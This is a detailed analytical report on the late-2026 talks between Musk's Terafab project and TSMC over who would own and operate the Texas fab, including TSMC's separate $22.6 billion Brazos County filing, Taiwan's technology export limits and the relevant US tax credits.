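On 7 October, within days of confirming the talks, Musk rejected most of the speculation about them. "No, we will build and run the fab," he wrote on X, and said there should be "ZERO doubt about that". He said TSMC could perhaps sublease part of Terafab if it wanted to, "but nothing more than that". The full wording appears in webindia123's *Elon Musk rules out wider TSMC role in Texas Terafab* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI.

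Accounts differ on what Musk was answering. Webindia123 describes a post about the discussions with TSMC, while Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, describes a video. According to 박, Reuters reported that Musk was responding to speculation that TSMC would own and operate Terafab. All three could be right if someone had posted a video of a commentator making that prediction. The idea probably came from Culpan's report of 2 October, but none of these accounts describes Musk as replying to Culpan himself. In any case, his "No" answered a claim about who would own and run the factory, and he did not take back his statement that the two companies were talking.

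Some of the coverage made the post sound more definite than it was. Wallstreetcn reported that the two sides were considering only a lease of part of the site. But Musk wrote "maybe" and "if they want", which sounds more like a concession he was willing to make than a description of what was being negotiated. The headline of Shilov's article that day described his suggestion as a "cleanroom" sublease, but Musk mentioned only "part of the Terafab". In a nine-square-kilometre complex, that could equally be bare land where TSMC would put up its own building. A sublease is strictly a lease granted by an existing tenant, but Musk did not explain who the landlord would be and may simply have meant "lease".

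webindia123 also has Wei discussing the talks before Musk's post, which conflicts with Chen's account that TSMC first acknowledged them on 15 October. The story attributes this to an earlier report by the broadcaster TaiwanPlus and follows it with Wei's April estimate of how long a new fab takes, so someone probably mixed his old remarks with the new story.

Musk's post used capital letters for emphasis, but it may not have been his final position. DIGITIMES later reported that he was softening, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*.

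### Intel says it is staying

On 7 October, before an event in Tokyo marking Intel's 50 years in Japan, Lip-Bu Tan told Bloomberg that Intel would remain part of Terafab, the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology reported. News of the TSMC talks had worried Intel's investors, and the shares fell by as much as 3.9%, according to Wallstreetcn.

Tan was probably responding to those talks, not to Musk's post. Phoenix Technology published its summary of the interview about two hours before Wallstreetcn's news flash on the post, and the summary does not mention the post. If so, Tan committed Intel to staying while TSMC still seemed a possible operator of the factory. His statement is therefore a little stronger than if he had made it a few hours later, after Musk had publicly ruled TSMC out.

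Tan's statement was still weak evidence that Terafab would use Intel's 14A process. Shilov's headline described Intel as reaffirming a "14A node deal", but in the Chinese accounts of the interview Tan speaks only of the project and does not name a process. Intel could stay in Terafab as a packaging company or an adviser even if no one in Texas ever ran 14A. Tan also had little to gain from sounding doubtful, because he needed other customers for 14A and they would have noticed if the best-known prospect seemed likely to withdraw.

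Musk's post helped Intel more than Tan's interview did. A factory run by Musk's companies needs a manufacturing process from another company, and Intel was the only one that had publicly offered its process.

### Musk's case for running it himself

Musk did not give reasons in the post. He came closer to explaining three days later, when he appeared by video link at X Takeover, a Tesla fan event in Austin. 박 reports from the event that he plans to modify standard tools and add custom ones at bottlenecks. He would need to run the factory to do this, because a fab's operator decides whether anyone may take a working machine apart.

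The plan makes most sense at the scale Musk talks about. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which project the finest patterns onto the wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. If a scanner exposes 160 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time and has to expose each wafer 20 times, once per layer, it can handle about 4,600 wafers a month. A factory making a million wafers a month would need about 217 scanners. ASML sold fewer than 50 in 2025, and Musk would be competing for them with TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers. If his engineers made each scanner 10% faster, he would need 20 fewer, which would save him roughly $4 billion and, more importantly, several months of ASML's entire EUV output.

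The argument is much weaker at the scale of Terafab's first phase. A fab making 10,000 wafers a month would need two or three of these scanners. Making them 10% faster would hardly be worth the risk to yield, particularly for a team running its first fab.

That risk is easy to underestimate. If the faster scanner spoiled an extra 0.5% of the chips at each of the 20 exposures, the fab would lose about 10% of the chips that would otherwise have worked. It would process 10% more wafers but end up with slightly fewer good chips than before. A loss of half a percent per exposure is also hard to spot, because the affected chips may not fail until an electrical test weeks later. By then the modified machine would have exposed tens of thousands more wafers.

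Intel had a similar problem in the 1980s, when engineers adjusted a process while moving it between factories and yields fell. It responded with a policy called Copy Exactly!, under which a new fab had to match the original in its machines, settings and even details of its piping unless there was a very good reason to change something. That precedent counts against Musk's plan to take Intel's newest process and modify the machines it ran on. Gary Jiang, Terafab's director, would know the policy well from his years at Intel.

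Musk is broadly right that chipmakers don't use custom-made tools, since they buy most of their machines from the same few suppliers. But he understates how much chipmakers influence those machines before they become standard. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all invested in ASML in 2012, partly to speed up its work on EUV. Chipmakers also spend years working with toolmakers to adapt equipment to each new process.

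Tesla has experience making its own production equipment, but its record is mixed. It bought Grohmann, a German maker of automated production lines, in a deal announced in 2016, and it designed much of the machinery for its own battery cells. Musk admitted in 2018 that Tesla had automated Model 3 production too heavily. In 2020 he presented a dry method of coating battery electrodes, which took about five years to reach volume production for both electrodes. That Tesla eventually succeeded counts in his favour, but five years is a long time for a fab, because its machines lose value whether or not they make chips.

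Musk would also like to change the cleanroom. In January he bet on a podcast that Tesla would have a 2-nanometre fab in which he could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar. He reasoned that a fab needs to keep only the wafers clean, not the whole room. Existing fabs already do some of this, with sealed boxes for moving wafers and filtered enclosures around the machines. But technicians have to open the machines for repairs, and cigar smoke contains ammonia, which can neutralise the acid that develops the pattern in a modern light-sensitive resist. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* joked that having TSMC in charge would rule out burgers and cigars. The disagreement is serious because a company that thinks the industry over-engineers its factories will want to run one differently, and it cannot do that as TSMC's customer or landlord.

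Control would also let Musk decide how quickly Terafab expanded. He had complained since November 2025 that suppliers expanded more slowly than he wanted. If TSMC ran Terafab, it would decide when to order more machines and how many engineers to send, and it had said it planned capacity around its own view of demand. Musk could gain some influence by guaranteeing purchases, but his staff would not be learning to run the next phase on their own.

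### What Wei said on 15 October

TSMC held its third-quarter earnings call eight days after Musk's post. The prepared remarks, which 张 gives in Chinese translation, cover new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan but do not mention Terafab. Wei discussed it when taking questions, after saying that TSMC was also considering sites outside Arizona.

Duprey quotes Wei in English as saying that TSMC was talking to "one of our customers who is trying to build a fab, Terafab", and was checking whether it could use that capacity. An analyst then asked about ownership. Wei answered, "We are still in discussion," and added, "Either way it would be possible," but said the plant "must be run by TSMC".

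In Duprey's account, the analyst asked whether TSMC would own the facility; in 张's, the question was whether TSMC would own and operate the fabs. In 张's version, Wei's "either way" could cover operation as well as ownership, but his next remark makes clear that he was flexible only about ownership and insisted that TSMC run the factory. 박's Korean account supports the same reading.

His flexibility on ownership is not very surprising, because TSMC already runs a fab in Japan that is partly owned by customers and is building another such fab in Germany. Running an advanced-node fab owned mostly or wholly by a customer would be new for TSMC, but the daily work inside the cleanroom need not change much.

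In the chip industry, "capacity" usually means the number of wafers a fab can process in a month, and customers book it from TSMC. Wei was describing the reverse, with TSMC using capacity that a customer would build. Terafab had no capacity in October 2026, since SpaceX had only begun clearing the site, so he must have meant future capacity. That could be a fully equipped fab or just a building with power and water. Either would be useful to TSMC, which was short of fabs. If a customer paid for the building, TSMC would avoid some of the cost and perhaps some of the wait.

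Several reports put this more strongly or more specifically than Wei did:

- 张's introduction has TSMC exploring the use of Terafab's "idle capacity". The word "idle" is not in the translated quotations further down the same article, and it suggests that Musk would have finished production lines standing unused.
- The introduction also has TSMC insisting on "leading" any joint factory, which could include owning it or deciding how to invest. In the quotation, Wei claims only its operation.
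- Chen's headline called control of the fab "non-negotiable". That is a fair inference from "must", but Wei was also speaking in the middle of a negotiation, when companies often state their opening position as if it were final.

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), from Taiwan's national news agency, is closer to the tone of the call. It describes Wei as evaluating the possibility of working with the project, which allows for the talks ending without an agreement.

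### Why TSMC would insist

Wei did not explain his condition in any of the quoted exchanges. Most of the reasons suggested for it come from journalists and people in the industry, and some are more convincing than others.

박 reports that Musk's companies want to be deeply involved in the machines and the manufacturing process, and that chipmakers fear a customer who learns enough this way will become a competitor. On this reading, Wei was willing to use Terafab's buildings or money as long as TSMC controlled access to the process. 박 adds that Wei did not mention technology transfer on the call.

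He came close to the subject in June, when he spoke to shareholders about protecting trade secrets from Intel, which is also a partner in Terafab. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel, over the risk that he would pass on its secrets. Intel denied any wrongdoing. Having gone to court over one executive, TSMC is unlikely to let another company's engineers adjust its production line in a building where Intel may also have staff.

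Running the fab would protect TSMC's process much better, though not completely. TSMC would control the recipes stored on the machines, decide who entered the cleanroom and employ the engineers who traced the faults. The site's owner would still see deliveries of gases and chemicals and how much power each part of the building used, and a rival could learn something about the process from that information. Musk could also hire TSMC's engineers when they finished their time in Texas. But the recipe for a leading-edge node is far too large to reconstruct from delivery notes or for one person to memorize.

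Responsibility for yield is another likely reason, although neither Wei nor the reporters covering the call mentioned it. Customers come to TSMC because they expect a known share of their chips to work, and in April Wei listed excellent manufacturing and customers' trust among the things a foundry needs. Musk's plan to modify the machines would make a shared operation very difficult. If yield fell after his engineers had sped up a scanner, TSMC might blame the scanner while Musk blamed the recipe, and both could be partly right. They would also have to agree who paid for the ruined wafers, at perhaps $20,000 each. If one company controlled both the machines and the recipe, it would avoid most of these disputes.

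The same concern would apply to any other customer whose chips TSMC made there. Apple or Nvidia, for example, would be unlikely to accept the explanation that the factory's owner had been improving the equipment.

Duprey suggests that TSMC wants operating control to protect its profit margin. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, expected overseas fabs to take nearly 2 percentage points off gross margin in 2026 and 3 to 4 points over the next few years. At the third quarter's revenue, 3 to 4 points would be worth about $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a quarter. But the link to Terafab is Duprey's own. Control would not make Texas a cheap place to manufacture, and a TSMC-run fab there might well reduce the margin further while it ramped up.

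TSMC's description of how it manages its existing fabs provides a better version of this argument. According to 张's transcript, Wei described converting machines from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production and shifting capacity between three generations of process as demand changed. Huang expected this flexibility, along with higher productivity, to offset some of the extra costs. TSMC can make these changes because it runs all the fabs involved. It could not easily move machines or orders in and out of a fab where Musk's managers made the decisions.

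In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026), published the day after the call, Chen cites unnamed supply chain sources who thought the call's important message was that TSMC had become more explicit about the bargaining power its lead in technology and scale gave it. This helps explain why Wei could make such a demand in public, but not why he wanted to run the factory. A company with the same strength could have asked for a higher price or a longer purchase guarantee instead.

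TSMC raised its forecast for revenue growth in 2026 from slightly over 40% to about 44%. It was building nearly 20 fabs and would have no trouble finding enough orders to fill them if the talks with Musk failed. Still, Wei did not want to leave the business to others.

Musk was in a weaker position, at least in the short term. SpaceX spent $15.83 billion of its $18.37 billion in capital spending on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026, as Duprey notes. On that quarter's call, Musk told investors he understood from Nvidia that "we will receive a very small percentage of their GPUs next year". GPUs are the processors that do most AI computing, and TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced ones. Until Terafab has a working production line, Musk depends on TSMC's fabs for many of the chips his companies design and for most of those they buy from Nvidia.

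## Whether both accounts can be true

Musk and Wei contradict each other only if they were talking about the same cleanrooms. A nine-square-kilometre site has room for several fabs with different operators, so whether both accounts are true depends on how the companies divide the work. The table compares four possible arrangements by who owns the building, buys the tools, supplies the process technology and operates the fab.

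| Arrangement | Building | Tools | Process | Operator | Fits Musk's post? | Fits Wei's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. TSMC owns and runs the whole plant | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | No | Yes |
| 2. TSMC rents and runs one part | SpaceX | TSMC in its part (or SpaceX, if it rents out an equipped fab), Musk's companies in the rest | TSMC in its part, probably Intel in the rest | TSMC in its part, Musk's companies in the rest | Yes | Yes, if "the fab" means only TSMC's part |
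| 3. Musk's companies run the plant with TSMC's process under licence | SpaceX | Musk's companies | TSMC | Musk's companies | No, because a licence is more than a sublease | No |
| 4. TSMC builds its own fab nearby and Terafab buys from it | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | Yes, since Musk still runs Terafab | Yes, but TSMC would not be using Terafab's capacity |

Culpan thought something close to the first arrangement was the most likely, but it is the one Musk rejected most clearly. Having SpaceX build the plant and TSMC only run it would not reconcile the two accounts, because Musk said SpaceX would do both.

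The licence would fit neither Musk's statement nor Wei's condition. Musk would operate the factory, but he had limited TSMC to a sublease and "nothing more than that". Wei would have to hand over TSMC's process to another operator, which his condition rules out. TSMC does license technology in some circumstances. Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC helped to found, is building a fab in Singapore with NXP and planned to use processes licensed from TSMC. But those processes run from 130 to 40 nanometres, and TSMC introduced even the newest of them in 2008, so it has much less to lose by sharing them with Vanguard than by sharing N2 with Musk.

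The fourth arrangement fits both statements easily because it keeps the two factories separate. Terafab might, for example, buy finished wafers from TSMC and package the chips with memory it had made itself, since Musk wants logic, memory and packaging in one facility. But according to Wccftech, that plan was meant to free Tesla from relying on any outside partner, and under this arrangement Tesla would still rely on TSMC. The arrangement also doesn't match Wei's description of the talks, which was about capacity that a customer would build. The companies may end up with it if those talks fail, and TSMC has since filed for a Texas factory of its own.

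A sublease could save TSMC some time compared with building its own fab. Wei estimated that construction takes two to three years, so a fab started in early 2027 would be ready for production between 2029 and 2030. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) takes this estimate as its theme. SpaceX hoped to finish its first phase by the end of 2028. The saving would disappear if SpaceX fell a year behind, which is quite possible for a company building its first fab.

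### What "the fab" covers

Only the second arrangement fits both statements and has TSMC working inside Terafab. It depends on a narrow reading of Wei's answer, which Zhang quotes as "the fab has to be run by TSMC".

Wei's wording counts against that reading. He had just described a customer trying to build "a fab, Terafab", so "the fab" would naturally mean all of Terafab. He could also easily have said that TSMC would run only its own part. Musk had publicly suggested a sublease eight days earlier, but Wei did not mention one in any of the quoted exchanges.

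Other details support the narrow reading. Wei said TSMC was checking whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and a condition about who operates the fabs makes most sense for the capacity TSMC would use. Zhang said the analyst had asked about any facility that came out of the talks, which might be one building. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, in *台积电称正与马斯克讨论Terafab项目* (2026), likewise reported that TSMC had to operate "the fabs concerned".

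黃偉柏 (2026), in the article *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives a version that sounds broader, in which TSMC must operate the fab under any form of cooperation, including a joint venture. This specifies who would operate a shared fab but not how much of Terafab the two companies would share. If they cooperated on one building, TSMC could insist on running it and have no say over the others.

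The word "the" can't settle the matter. Duprey quotes Wei as saying "must be run by TSMC", but the subject, "a Texas plant", is Duprey's own wording. Chinese has no direct equivalent of "the", so the Chinese reports can't show whether Wei used it, and he was answering in his second language. "Fab" is also ambiguous at TSMC, which calls its whole Arizona site Fab 21, though its executives also talk about the first, second and third fabs there.

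Intel's involvement is better evidence than the grammar that both accounts can be true. TSMC is very unlikely to run Intel's 14A process, so as long as Intel supplies the process for part of the site, Wei's condition can sensibly apply only to the rest. If Intel left, TSMC could want the whole plant, and the two statements would then conflict directly.

Musk's post must also be read generously for both accounts to be true. He said his companies would "run the fab" but then allowed for a tenant in part of it, so he must have been willing to accept some exception. But he didn't say that a tenant could run its own production line. Some companies rent cleanroom space without operating it, and if Musk had that in mind, the second arrangement would not satisfy Wei.

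On balance, the narrow reading is more likely than the broad one, mainly because of Intel. Under that reading, both men could have been telling the truth, but this doesn't show that they had agreed on anything.

### Who would get the chips

As an invented example, suppose Terafab could process 100,000 wafers a month, and TSMC ran the part of the factory that could process 40,000 of them. Musk's companies would process the other 60,000 and keep all the chips from them, but the chips from TSMC's part could go to several buyers.

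If Musk's companies bought all of TSMC's output, Terafab would still supply only Tesla and SpaceX, even though TSMC would run 40% of the capacity. If TSMC sold all its wafers to Apple, Nvidia and other customers, only the other 60,000 wafers would be exclusive to Tesla and SpaceX. The companies could also divide TSMC's output. If Musk guaranteed to buy 25,000 of TSMC's wafers and TSMC sold the remaining 15,000 to other customers, his companies would get 85% of the site's output.

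Counting wafers understates what Musk might give up, because a new operator's yield is likely to be lower than TSMC's. In the earlier yield example, the worse fab got 33 working chips from each wafer and the better one 81. If Musk's part performed like the worse fab and TSMC's like the better one, Musk's 60,000 wafers would yield about 2 million chips a month and TSMC's 40,000 about 3.2 million. TSMC would make 62% of the working chips with 40% of the wafers. The gap should narrow as Musk's engineers learn, but in the early years he would have a strong reason to claim TSMC's output for himself.

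TSMC would have the opposite reason. Processing 40,000 wafers a month would cost about $9.6 billion a year at the $20,000 per wafer used earlier. TSMC can normally give one customer's unused capacity to another, but an exclusive contract would prevent that. If Tesla sold fewer robots than Musk expected, TSMC would have a largely idle fab in Texas while other customers waited for wafers. It would therefore want either a purchase guarantee or the right to sell the unused capacity to others.

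Wei's remarks suggest that he wanted at least some of the capacity for other customers. Duprey quotes him as saying that most of TSMC's large customers are in the United States and are asking for more capacity. But he gave this as his reason for expanding in the country generally, and he didn't say who would get chips from Terafab.

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk expects his own companies to use the full terawatt eventually, so any chips TSMC sold to others would leave him further from his target. He might still accept this, because rent from TSMC would help pay for the site and his companies could buy some of the chips indirectly. For example, TSMC could make processors for Nvidia in Texas, and SpaceX could buy them from Nvidia. But "exclusive supply" would then mean only that Musk's companies kept the output of the part of the factory they ran.

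The split also makes little sense at the size of Terafab's first phase. TSMC's 40% of roughly 10,000 wafers a month would be only 4,000, which would hardly justify sending a full engineering team to Texas. The companies would do better to give TSMC the whole first building and have Musk's staff start with the second. That could still count as TSMC renting one part of Terafab, but for some years it would be the only part making chips, and Musk would find it hard to say that he was running the fab.

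### How other companies share fabs

Seyfferth linked Terafab to the "Dresden model" in November, referring to TSMC's joint venture in eastern Germany. Chip companies can divide a fab between them in several ways, and the largest shareholder usually runs it.

| Site | Ownership | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| ESMC, Dresden | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each | TSMC |
| JASM, Kumamoto, Japan | TSMC about 86.5%; Sony 6%; Denso 5.5%; Toyota 2% | TSMC |
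| SSMC, Singapore | NXP 61.2%; TSMC 38.8% | The joint venture, which NXP controls |
| VSMC, Singapore | Vanguard 60%; NXP 40% | Vanguard |
| Yokkaichi, Japan | Kioxia owns the buildings; it holds 50.1% of the ventures that provide most of the tools, and SanDisk 49.9% | Kioxia |
| Agrate, Italy | STMicroelectronics owns the fab; Tower owns the tools in its part | STMicroelectronics |

Dresden is a good precedent for Wei's position. The fab's planned capacity happens to be 40,000 wafers a month, the same as TSMC's part in the invented example, but its shareholders don't have exclusive use of it. When the European Commission approved €5 billion of German state aid in 2024, it noted that the fab would be an open foundry, where any company could place orders. The fab will also make chips on 28 to 12 nanometre nodes, which are several generations old, so TSMC is risking less of its technology there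 than it would with N2 in Texas.

TSMC and Musk could copy the Dresden structure for one part of Terafab. A joint company would rent a building from SpaceX. TSMC would own most of the company and run the production line, while Musk's companies would hold a minority stake and could still build and run the rest of Terafab. Wei has said that ownership is negotiable, and Musk would only have to accept a tenant that his companies partly owned.

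Musk's suggestion of a sublease is closer to what happened in Agrate, near Milan. Tower, an Israeli foundry, agreed in 2021 to install its own machines in about a third of a new cleanroom belonging to STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker. STMicroelectronics kept control of operations, and Tower sent some of its staff to work in the fab. A chipmaker can therefore rent cleanroom space and own the machines in it without running the fab. If Musk meant this kind of sublease, he and Wei contradict each other.

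The flash memory complex at Yokkaichi shows that two companies can share a very large site for decades. Kioxia runs production, and each partner takes half the output of the jointly owned tools. The partners also develop the memory technology together, so they have few manufacturing secrets to keep from each other. None of these precedents involves two rivals running different processes, as Terafab would.

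### Intel and TSMC on one site

The two companies would need separate production lines. Intel plans to make 14A with High-NA scanners, a newer and more expensive kind of EUV machine that can print finer patterns. Wei told analysts in October that TSMC would start using them in 2030, according to 张. Apart from the scanners, the two lines could use many of the same kinds of machine, but one company couldn't briefly borrow the other's etcher. It would first have to adjust the machine to its own recipe and test it on wafers, and the machine might contaminate them. Terafab would therefore need two sets of tools and two teams of process engineers, and would lose some of the savings Musk hopes to get from a very large factory.

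Separate lines would also make trade secrets easier to protect. TSMC could have its own building, entrances, computer network and system for moving wafers. It would want to keep out Musk's staff as well as Intel's, since Wei also counts Tesla as a competitor, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s CEO Calls Intel a Formidable Competitor but Says No Shortcuts Exist*.

Technicians from the toolmakers would still visit both buildings. They already service machines for rival chipmakers and promise to keep each customer's information confidential. This usually works, but in 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer, who had joined the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, with obtaining N2 secrets from people still at TSMC. This risk already exists, but a second building next door would give people from competing companies more chances to meet.

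Chipmakers can share utilities more easily than they can share machines. TSMC and its smaller rival UMC both have fabs in Taiwan's science parks, where they rely on the same public power and water supplies. At Terafab, SpaceX would supply the power and water, and TSMC would have no public grid to fall back on if the gas plant failed.

Even a short power failure can be expensive. In June 2019 the power at Yokkaichi went off for 13 minutes, and production took about a month to recover. Western Digital, Kioxia's partner at the time, estimated that it lost about six exabytes of flash memory, enough for six million one-terabyte drives. TSMC would probably want its own backup supply in Texas and a contract that made SpaceX pay for ruined wafers, because running the fab would not by itself protect TSMC from its landlord's mistakes.

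The building could cause disagreements. Musk thinks that modern fabs "are getting clean rooms wrong" (Lin, 2026), while TSMC would want cleanrooms much like those it already has. SpaceX could build each company its own type, but it would need to know early whether TSMC was coming, because the floors, air systems and pipework depend on the machines. If TSMC signed a lease after SpaceX had finished a building to Musk's design, much of the inside might have to be ripped out.

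These problems don't rule out Intel and TSMC sharing the site. They would be easiest to manage if the companies had separate buildings and utilities, but the more they separated their operations, the less TSMC would gain by choosing Terafab over its own land elsewhere in Texas.

### Taiwan's limits on exporting the technology

TSMC also needs permission from Taiwan's government, which reviews large overseas investments. In November 2025, an official at Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council described the limit on chip technology as "N-2", meaning that TSMC may use a process abroad only if it is at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan.

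The effect on Terafab depends on how officials count generations. TSMC plans to start mass-producing A14 in Taiwan in 2028. A16, a version of N2 that delivers power through the back of the wafer, comes between N2 and A14. If A16 counts as a generation, N2 will be two behind A14, and TSMC could run it in Texas by the time SpaceX had a building ready. If A16 doesn't count, N2 will be only one behind, and TSMC would be limited to the older N3.

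TSMC already plans to make both N2 and A16 at its third Arizona fab, so it seems to expect the government to be fairly flexible. The government could therefore probably accept N2 in Texas too, at least if TSMC ran the fab. It might still object to Terafab for reasons that don't apply in Arizona, since TSMC would be working in another company's building with Intel close by.

A second law would make a leak more serious. Taiwan's National Security Act protects trade secrets in "national core key technologies", and the official list includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, which covers every process TSMC might plausibly use at Terafab. A TSMC engineer who helped a colleague from Musk's side with a recipe could be jailed as well as dismissed if this took a protected secret abroad without authorisation.

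These rules are an even bigger obstacle to a licence than Wei's condition. Musk could persuade TSMC to change its mind about who operates the fab, but TSMC would then need the Taiwanese government's permission for a foreign company to use one of the island's most valuable technologies.

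## TSMC's own Texas factory and the state of the talks in December 2026

### The first reports of a Texas campus

TSMC was looking at Texas for a factory of its own before Musk confirmed any talks. On 30 September Reuters reported, citing two people close to the matter, that the company was considering investing in the state but had not decided. Bloomberg's report a day later described a campus of several fabs at $20 billion or more each. Stan, summarising that report, added that TSMC had also considered Singapore and would not comment on market rumours.

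Any investment in Texas would come on top of what TSMC has promised Arizona. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion and the number of fabs from six to ten. That is about $25 billion per extra fab, so Bloomberg's figure for Texas looks realistic. TSMC will need many years to spend the Arizona total, which is more than four times its capital budget for 2026.

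Wei said on 15 October that TSMC might still want a site in a second state because demand was "still far above our capability today to supply" (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*). He added that TSMC had sent evaluation teams to Texas and was still deliberating.

He confirmed the talks about Terafab, a separate plan, on the same call. On its own campus, TSMC would buy the land, build the fabs and sell the chips to anyone, while at Terafab it would use capacity that Musk's companies had built. The teams Wei sent could have been looking at either plan or both.

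### The Brazos County filing

By late November, TSMC's own plan had a location and a budget. The company's Arizona subsidiary has applied for a Texas tax break on a $22.6 billion project in Brazos County, which borders Terafab's county. The site covers more than 3,200 acres (13 square kilometres) near College Station, home of Texas A&M University. KXXV's *TSMC seeks school tax break for proposed College Station semiconductor campus* (2026) reported that the site is outside the city limits but inside the city's school district.

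The money would pay for one fab, though the land has room for more. The budget allots about $14 billion to machinery and $8.6 billion to buildings and other property, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*. TSMC expects to create at least 2,099 permanent jobs with an average salary of $133,000. Construction would employ more than 9,800 people, as 謝 (2026) reported in *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*. At the Arizona cost per wafer used earlier for Terafab, $22.6 billion would buy capacity for about 14,000 wafers a month, somewhat more than Terafab's first phase.

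TSMC would start building in 2027 and begin commercial production in 2031. *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the equipment budget falls in 2030, so the company would buy most of its machines once the building was nearly ready. The plans in the filing also include a workshop for making masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. A new chip design needs dozens of masks, and making them on site would save time whenever a customer changed a design.

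The fab would make chips at 2 nanometres or below. Taiwan lets TSMC take a process abroad only once it is two generations old. That rule should be less of a problem for the fab by 2031 than it would be for Terafab in 2029. TSMC has introduced a major new node roughly every three years, so N2 should be about two generations behind by 2031, even if officials don't count A16 as a generation.

Renting from Musk might save TSMC up to a year. SpaceX hoped to finish Terafab's first phase by the end of 2028. TSMC first reported the building for its second Arizona fab complete in April 2025, and expects volume production there more than two years after that. At that pace, it would start making chips inside Terafab in the first half of 2031, probably not much sooner than in Brazos County. But TSMC didn't plan to move machines into the Arizona building until 2026. If it equipped Terafab as soon as SpaceX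 finished the building, it might start production in 2030. The extra output would be valuable because TSMC can't meet demand, but SpaceX would have to finish its first fab on time.

The date of TSMC's application is less clear. Both 黃 and 謝 say TSMC applied on 23 November, but on 24 November the county announced that the state comptroller, who runs Texas's finances, had already recommended the application. The comptroller has 60 days to decide after receiving a complete application, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI) Process and Timeline*. An overnight decision on a project this size is unlikely, so TSMC probably filed weeks earlier and the documents became public on 23 November.

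### Building costs and the federal tax credit

Chips cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, but estimates of the difference vary widely. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, put it at 50% in 2022. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab would cost her company between 5% and 20% more. But Chang was talking about the cost of manufacturing, and Su about what a customer pays.

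Much of the extra cost comes from the building. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in January 2023 that building and fitting out a fab could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. The machines cost about the same anywhere, because the same few companies supply them.

The federal investment tax credit offsets a large part of this. Congress created it in 2022 at 25% and raised it to 35% in 2025. A company that builds a chip factory gets back 35% of what it spends on the production buildings and machinery once they enter service. Land and offices don't count. If the company owes too little tax to use the credit, it can take it as cash. If all the spending on a $20 billion fab qualified, the $7 billion credit would reduce the fab's effective cost to $13 billion. Over a five-year write-off, the annual expense would fall from $4 billion to $2.6 billion.

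If the buildings in the Brazos budget would cost a quarter as much in Taiwan, their cost would fall from $8.6 billion to about $2.2 billion, and the cost of the whole fab to about $16.2 billion. Without the federal credit, TSMC would therefore pay about 40% more to build in Texas. If all the spending qualified for the credit, the Texas fab would cost it $14.7 billion, less than the fab in Taiwan. This comparison is rough because Huang was talking about Arizona several years ago, some of the $8.6 billion wouldn't qualify, and Taiwan has its own tax credits. The federal credit can remove most of the extra cost of building in the United States, but it doesn't offset higher American wages once the fab is running.

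To qualify for the credit, a company must begin construction before 1 January 2027, but TSMC's filing gives 2027 as the start of construction. If TSMC keeps to that schedule and Congress does nothing, the project will miss out on up to $7.9 billion.

TSMC could try to qualify before the end of the year. The Treasury's rules accept significant physical work, such as digging foundations, but not planning or clearing land. A company can also qualify by spending 5% of the project's total cost, which would be about $1.1 billion for the Brazos County project. TSMC had not made a final investment decision when it filed, so it is unlikely to do either in time.

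An extension by Congress would be simpler. According to Stan, TSMC's campus depended on one, but as of 1 October there was no way for an extension to pass in 2026. Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that writes tax law, and Ron Wyden, its senior Democrat, said they were committed to extending the credit. Their support makes an extension in 2027 more likely, and Congress could backdate it. TSMC's decision to file for a 2027 start suggests that it is counting on this or sees little harm in preparing while it waits.

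SpaceX faces the same deadline, which may explain why it planned to start large-scale construction in December 2026. The credit would be worth up to $5.9 billion on the $16.8 billion first phase, far more than the $30 million the governor offered.

The deadline may also make Terafab more attractive to TSMC. If SpaceX starts constructing a building in time, it can claim the credit on that building even without an extension from Congress, and could pass some of the saving on to a tenant through lower rent. Machines that TSMC installed there later might also qualify, depending on how the tax authorities treated a tenant's equipment in a building someone else had started. The credit on $14 billion of machinery would be $4.9 billion. Neither company has said it is considering this arrangement, though their tax lawyers are probably looking at it.

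### What Texas is offering, and what TSMC has promised

TSMC has applied for a much smaller tax break under a state programme called JETI, short for the Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act. Texas school districts get much of their funding from property tax, and a large factory can owe them a great deal. Under JETI, a company pays less of the tax that covers a district's running costs. The reduction lasts ten years and is given in return for minimum levels of investment and hiring, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office. The company still pays the full separate tax that repays the district's debts.

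The agreement would save TSMC an estimated $354.1 million over 20 years by cutting the fab's operating tax from $759.3 million to $405.2 million, according to the state figures in GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). The agreement halves the taxable value of eligible property from 2032 to 2041, and by 2042 the yearly bill is about the same as it would be without it. The saving is about 1.6% of the cost of the project and less than 5% of the maximum federal credit.

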